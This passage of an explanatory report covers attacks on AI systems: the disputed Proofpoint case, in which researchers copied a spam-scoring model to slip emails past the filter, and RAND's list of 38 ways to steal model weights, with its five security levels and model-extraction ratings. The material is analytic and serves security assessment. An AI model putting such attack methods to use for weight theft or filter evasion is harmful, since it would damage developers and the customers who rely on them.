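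Proofpoint and MITRE disagree about how much this attack achieved. According to MITRE's account, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the emails went undetected. Proofpoint objected in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied score was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also had a newer filter. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity and advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses or remove the scores from the headers.

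Proofpoint didn't deny that the researchers had copied the scoring model. Whether the copy would have helped a spammer reach many customers is still disputed, and a test on one installation couldn't settle the question for all of them.

The case also shows that incident counts depend on classification. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it under "adversarial example". That describes the final step, but a search for model theft would miss the case.

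### RAND's assessment of weight theft

Because so few thefts are known, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) relied on expert judgement in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. They list 38 ways to steal a leading model's weights, in nine groups. The methods include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribing employees, entering a building and tampering with equipment before delivery. According to RAND's newsletter *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), they range from simple deception to a military takeover.

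The report also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
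| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues reviewed published work and interviewed about 30 specialists from security, AI companies and government. They then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack method. They had to extrapolate from attacks on other kinds of organisation because no one had a record of successful and failed attempts on leading AI developers.

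Small errors in such estimates can add up. Suppose an attacker tries all 38 methods and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

If the chance for each method is 0.1%, the total is about 4%. Experts can hardly tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by judgement alone. The methods also aren't independent, since one good defence may block several. The list is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a developer's security than for predicting how often thefts will happen.

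Expert ratings can also hide the difference between an attack that is easy to carry out and one that produces a valuable copy, which may call for different ratings. RAND's guide *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of copying an unprotected model through its answers as low to moderate, and the consequences as high. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, sending the queries was easy, but the surrogate models seem to have gained almost no accuracy from the answers.

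Less is known about which level the leading laboratories have reached. In a later report on protecting the research ideas behind models, RAND writes that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels, but this is a guess about common practice, not the result of an inspection. For Anthropic, the evidence is the company's own account. In May 2025 it announced stronger protection for its newest model's weights, but its policy excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, which roughly correspond to the attackers in the top levels.

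An outside auditor could test a laboratory against RAND's security levels, ideally by attempting some of the 38 attack methods RAND lists. The audit would cover only the copies of the weights that the auditor could inspect. Mistral's model leaked through a customer's employee, so a developer that gives its weights to customers also depends on each customer to protect them.
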